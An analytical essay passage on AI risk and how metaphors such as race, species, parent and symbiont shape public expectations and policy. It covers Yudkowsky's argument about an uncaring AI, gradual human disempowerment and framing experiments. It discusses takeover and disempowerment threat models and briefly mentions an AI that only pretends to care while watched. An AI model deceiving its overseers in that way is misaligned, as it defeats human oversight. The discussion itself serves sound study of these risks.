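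A better answer is that sparing people takes so little energy that an AI would need to care about them only very slightly. An AI that spent a billionth of its energy on human welfare would use less than half of that to leave the gap. People give up a much larger share of their income to protect mountain gorillas. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI want to. His argument therefore shows only that we can't rely on the size of the solar system to protect us from an AI that doesn't care about us at all.

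Leaving people the land and power they use would be a tiny sacrifice only for an AI that already had most of the Sun's energy. While the AI was still confined to the Earth, that land and power would be a large share of everything within its reach. An AI that cared only slightly about people might be generous later, but people would first have to survive the period when generosity required a much larger sacrifice.

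### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI attacked them or wanted power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its income came from AI companies instead, it would have less to lose by ignoring everyone else.

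AI could displace people through many ordinary decisions. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that let AI manage everything. Students might decide not to train as translators because they expected AI to take the jobs, which would leave employers with fewer translators to choose from and more reason to use AI. Companies that profited from these changes could spend some of the money persuading voters and politicians to allow more.

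People wouldn't necessarily become poor. Suppose AI made the economy 100 times larger while people's share of its income fell from nearly all to 2%. They would have about twice as much income as today, but very little say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute disempowerment if, for example, AI's demand for land then made food ten times as expensive relative to people's incomes, and many couldn't afford enough to eat.

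Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't solve the problem, because the owners would still compete with one another. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people would probably resist these changes. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down. People might organise, refuse to use AI or vote for strict limits. They may also act before the technology is ready, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that happens because people expect very advanced AI.

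This is probably the best answer to gradual disempowerment, although Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail. How well it works depends heavily on when it happens. A strike by power workers today could shut down a country, but it would achieve nothing if robots already ran the power stations. If people react early to what they expect AI to do, as Jedlička thinks they might, they will still have jobs they can refuse to do.

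## Do metaphors of competition change what people expect and do?

If people resist AI early because of what they expect it to do, as Jedlička thinks they might, it matters where their expectations come from. Most people form them by comparing AI with something they already know. Cheng and Niederhoffer (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for metaphors for AI over 12 months, and found 20 common ones among more than 12,000 answers. The metaphors people chose, together with how warm, capable and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about 21% of the differences in trust in AI and 18% of the differences in willingness to use it. But someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief, so this doesn't show that metaphors change people's attitudes.

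### What each metaphor implies about displacement

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested in a 2024 talk that people should think of AI as something like a new digital species. He asked his audience not to take this too literally, and he expected the new species to be companions. But the word "species" applies to predators and prey, such as snakes and birds, as well as to companions, such as dogs and their owners.

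The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2025 that developers should give AI something like a mother's instincts, because he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one: a baby and its mother. Moravec had earlier put humans in the parent's role by calling machines humanity's progeny, and children normally outlive their parents and inherit their property.

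The table shows what five common metaphors suggest about displacement, and what would have to be true of AI for each suggestion to hold.

| Metaphor | What it suggests will happen to humans | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A new species | They compete with AI, and either lose or end up living on different resources | AI reproduces with heritable variation and needs things that people need |
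| A race between developers | Nothing in particular: the slower developers lose their position | Whoever finishes first gains a lead that nobody else can close |
| A symbiont | They coexist with AI or become part of something larger | Each side does better with the other, and this lasts |
| A domesticated animal | They stay in charge | People decide which systems get copied |
| A parent | They live under AI's protection | AI cares about people even when caring gets in the way of its other goals |

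A metaphor is only a label until someone tests whether it fits. Biologists can test whether two organisms are mutualists by separating them and seeing whether both do worse. A company could similarly take away its staff's AI assistants for a month. If the work hardly suffered, "symbiosis" would be a poor description of the company's operations. The parent metaphor is much harder to test, because a system that only pretended to care would behave well whenever it thought someone was watching. Hinton also admitted that he didn't know how to build the instincts he recommended.

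Writers who treat metaphors as labels can easily combine ones that conflict. In an essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Ultimate Team-Up*, the futurist John Smart calls AI a new symbiotic layer of life, says that people are domesticating it, and advises them to treat their personal AI systems like their children. He adds that life's older networks don't disappear when new ones emerge. All of this sounds reassuring, but the comparisons imply different things about who will be in charge, since a farmer decides which animals breed, while a good parent expects eventually to stop making a child's decisions.

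The choice of metaphor can have legal consequences. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in his 2023 review *AI Is Like…*, and argued that they affect policy at every stage from research to court rulings. If a judge compares a chatbot to a toaster, for instance, the maker may have to pay for the harm a defect causes, but if she compares its answers to a newspaper column, the maker may be able to claim free-speech protection. Avoiding analogies altogether would be very difficult, since even "artificial intelligence" is one. Maas warns mainly against using an analogy without noticing what it assumes.

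### The struggle for existence

Metaphors of competition moved between economics and biology long before anyone applied them to computers. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and wrote of a "struggle for existence" among tribes. Charles Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and realised that the argument applied to all animals and plants. The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin borrowed it for a later edition of *On the Origin of Species*. Friedrich Engels complained in 1875 that writers had applied the economists' idea of competition to nature and were now applying it back to society as a law of nature.

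Critics later called the policies defended in this way social Darwinism. Spencer opposed state help for the poor, and so did the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, who thought governments should let competition take its course. But Spencer had published his objections in 1851, eight years before Darwin's book, so he can't have derived them from it. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton used the same biology to defend nearly the opposite policy. He wanted society to influence who had children, and the eugenics movement he founded led American states to sterilise more than 60,000 people.

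The Russian geographer Peter Kropotkin disputed the description of nature as a competition. He had travelled through Siberia in the 1860s expecting to find animals of the same species fighting over food, and instead saw them struggling against snow and cold, often by helping one another. In *Mutual Aid* (1902), he argued that cooperation was as much a law of nature as competition, and he took this as support for a society without a state. He was answering the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. But Huxley didn't want people to imitate the struggle for existence. In 1893 he said that a society makes moral progress by resisting it.

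### A society built on symbiogenesis

At the end of their conversation, Bratton asked Agüera y Arcas whether society should rest on "social symbiogenesis" instead of social Darwinism, and Agüera y Arcas said yes. He had just warned against confusing how things are with how they should be. He thinks that Darwinian policies did harm partly because they rested on mistaken beliefs about nature, and that better science should change some of our ideas about what to do.

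He is right that facts can defeat a bad argument. The example of termites refutes the claim that helping the weak is futile because nature consists only of competition. But refuting an argument for one policy doesn't justify a different policy. To get from "mergers made life more complex" to "people should merge with AI", one also has to believe that people should want more complexity, whatever it does to them. The bacteria that became mitochondria helped produce a great deal of complexity, but most people wouldn't want to live as mitochondria do.

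Metaphors of cooperation can also serve people in power. The Roman historian Livy tells how the common people left Rome in protest, and the senator Menenius Agrippa used a fable to persuade them to return. In the fable, the other parts of the body grow tired of feeding the idle belly and stop, until they all begin to starve. This story of mutual dependence helped send the protesters back to work for the senators, although the protesters won officials of their own in the settlement. Someone who owned most of the world's AI could tell a similar story about symbiosis.

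### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

The choice of metaphor matters more if it can change what people want to do. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students to read a short report about rising crime in a made-up city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as their main influence.

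In their next experiment, a single word had almost the same effect, with 71% favouring enforcement after reading "beast" and 54% after "virus". But when people supplied a synonym for one of the words before reading a report without the metaphor, the two groups gave nearly identical answers (64% and 65%). In another version, people chose what to investigate further. When the metaphor was in the opening sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose the police or prisons, but the metaphor made no significant difference when it was in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what follows.

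Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and added a version of the report that called crime a problem. People ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 when the report called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called crime a virus and 1.10 when it called crime a problem. In the two experiments where people also ranked the policies beforehand, reading about crime moved them towards enforcement whichever word the report used. Among American participants, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

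According to *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016), Thibodeau and Boroditsky then changed the rules for deciding which answers counted as enforcement, reanalysed these data and found their effect after all. Christmann and Göhring's own experiment, with 115 Germans, found a statistically significant effect only when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, which the original study had included. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* reports another successful replication, but an effect that depends this much on how researchers sort the answers is unlikely to be large.

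Reviews of many experiments point to a small average effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes, roughly the difference between persuading 53.5% of one group and 46.5% of another. The correlation rose to 0.42 under the best conditions, when a message used one new metaphor early on for a familiar subject. The AI race is no longer a new metaphor. In politics, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) found larger effects from metaphorical concepts than from metaphorical words. A whole story about rivals, a finish line and a prize may therefore have a larger effect than the word "race".

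### Evidence about AI

There is little evidence about AI itself. The closest experiment was part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that also appealed to the good of all humanity. A fourth read no article.

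Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions, reducing by 27% agreement that the country should invest more in military AI, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. It's hard to say why, since Hawking's warning about war had no such effect. The experiment also can't show how race language affects people, because everyone in it, including the fourth group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. It tested whether a short article could change people's minds after they had heard about the race.

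Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested another kind of wording, which describes AI in human terms. They gave Americans one of two versions of a seven- or eight-page text about AI. One version said, for example, that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. People's views changed by about the same amount in both groups on 12 of the 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI. The result on the remaining measure was inconclusive.

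A further 97 people read articles warning of disaster, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety tests. A text's claims therefore seem to matter more than whether it describes machines in human terms. But the study measured all 815 participants' opinions straight after one reading session. Someone who hears about an AI race every week for ten years might respond differently.

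Polls show that many Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but they don't show that the metaphor of a race persuaded them. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can want their country to lead and still think stricter rules matter more. A politician who cites only the first poll leaves out this preference for stricter rules.

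### What race talk does in politics

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about this language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race could make countries suspicious of one another and less willing to cooperate, even if nobody was racing. An actual race could push developers to neglect safety. The winner of a race might gain too much power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

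The language of a race spread anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular among American officials after the release of ChatGPT: human-level AI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Combined with rivalry with China, these ideas became a strategy of putting speed ahead of almost everything else. Each idea could be wrong. If a second country can catch up within a year, for example, being first is worth much less.

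Opponents of regulation have used the race metaphor to argue their case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says that industry groups use the same argument cynically against antitrust law, and that others have used it against privacy rules. Their motives don't determine whether the argument is sound. A rule that slowed American companies without making anyone safer would be a bad rule even without competition from China. But the word "race" makes it easy to assume that every rule slows companies down, and some rules may speed up adoption, just as brakes let people drive faster than they would dare to without them.

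Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which quotes him, adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that the race framing is changing how people in both countries understand their relationship.

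### When a story can start a race

A simple example shows when such a story could be self-fulfilling. Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and if both hold back, each gets 40. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If anyone races, there is also a 20% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 500. The table shows what one country can expect on average.

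| | The other country races | The other country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −60 | −20 |
| **Hold back** | −100 | 40 |

A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because racing then yields −60 and holding back yields −100. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should also hold back. Holding back is the better choice if the country puts the chance of its rival holding back above 40%. A story that lowered this estimate from 60% to 30% would therefore make racing the better choice, even if nothing else changed.

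With a 5% chance of disaster instead, racing is better whatever the rival does (70 against 40 if the rival holds back, 22.5 against −25 if it races). In that case "race" describes the incentives accurately, and a friendlier metaphor would change nothing. Racing stops being better in every case once the chance of disaster reaches 10%. So the effect of the metaphor depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is, and governments may disagree.

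These numbers are invented, but researchers can build the same kind of reasoning into a proper model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses one to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. One situation it models, called Preemption, is a race in which developers cut corners on safety to release products sooner. A model is a much more useful way to talk about a race than most speeches, because a critic can say which assumption is wrong. The example also suggests that inspections could do more than a change of vocabulary, because a government could check whether its rival is training a dangerous model instead of guessing.

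### Pacing and brakes

In 2026 the argument moved to a slightly different metaphor. *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, both called for coordination over the speed of AI development. Runners also use the word "pace", so the new metaphor still allows for competition between companies and countries. But marathon runners hold back early to avoid collapsing, and several can agree to run together for most of the way. The metaphor therefore leaves room for restraint, but it doesn't show how to stop one runner from sprinting ahead, and doing that requires an agreement the others can check.

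President Trump refused to apply the brakes. His metaphor suggests that a driver who slows down falls behind, but racing drivers also brake before sharp bends because they may crash if they don't.

Both men's words could matter more than the experiments on metaphors suggest, because of who they are. When a newspaper calls AI development a race, a Chinese official learns very little about what the United States will do. When the president says the country won't slow down, she has good reason to think it less likely that the United States will hold back. If a company slows down and lets outsiders verify this, she has reason to think it more likely, whatever metaphor the company uses in its announcement.
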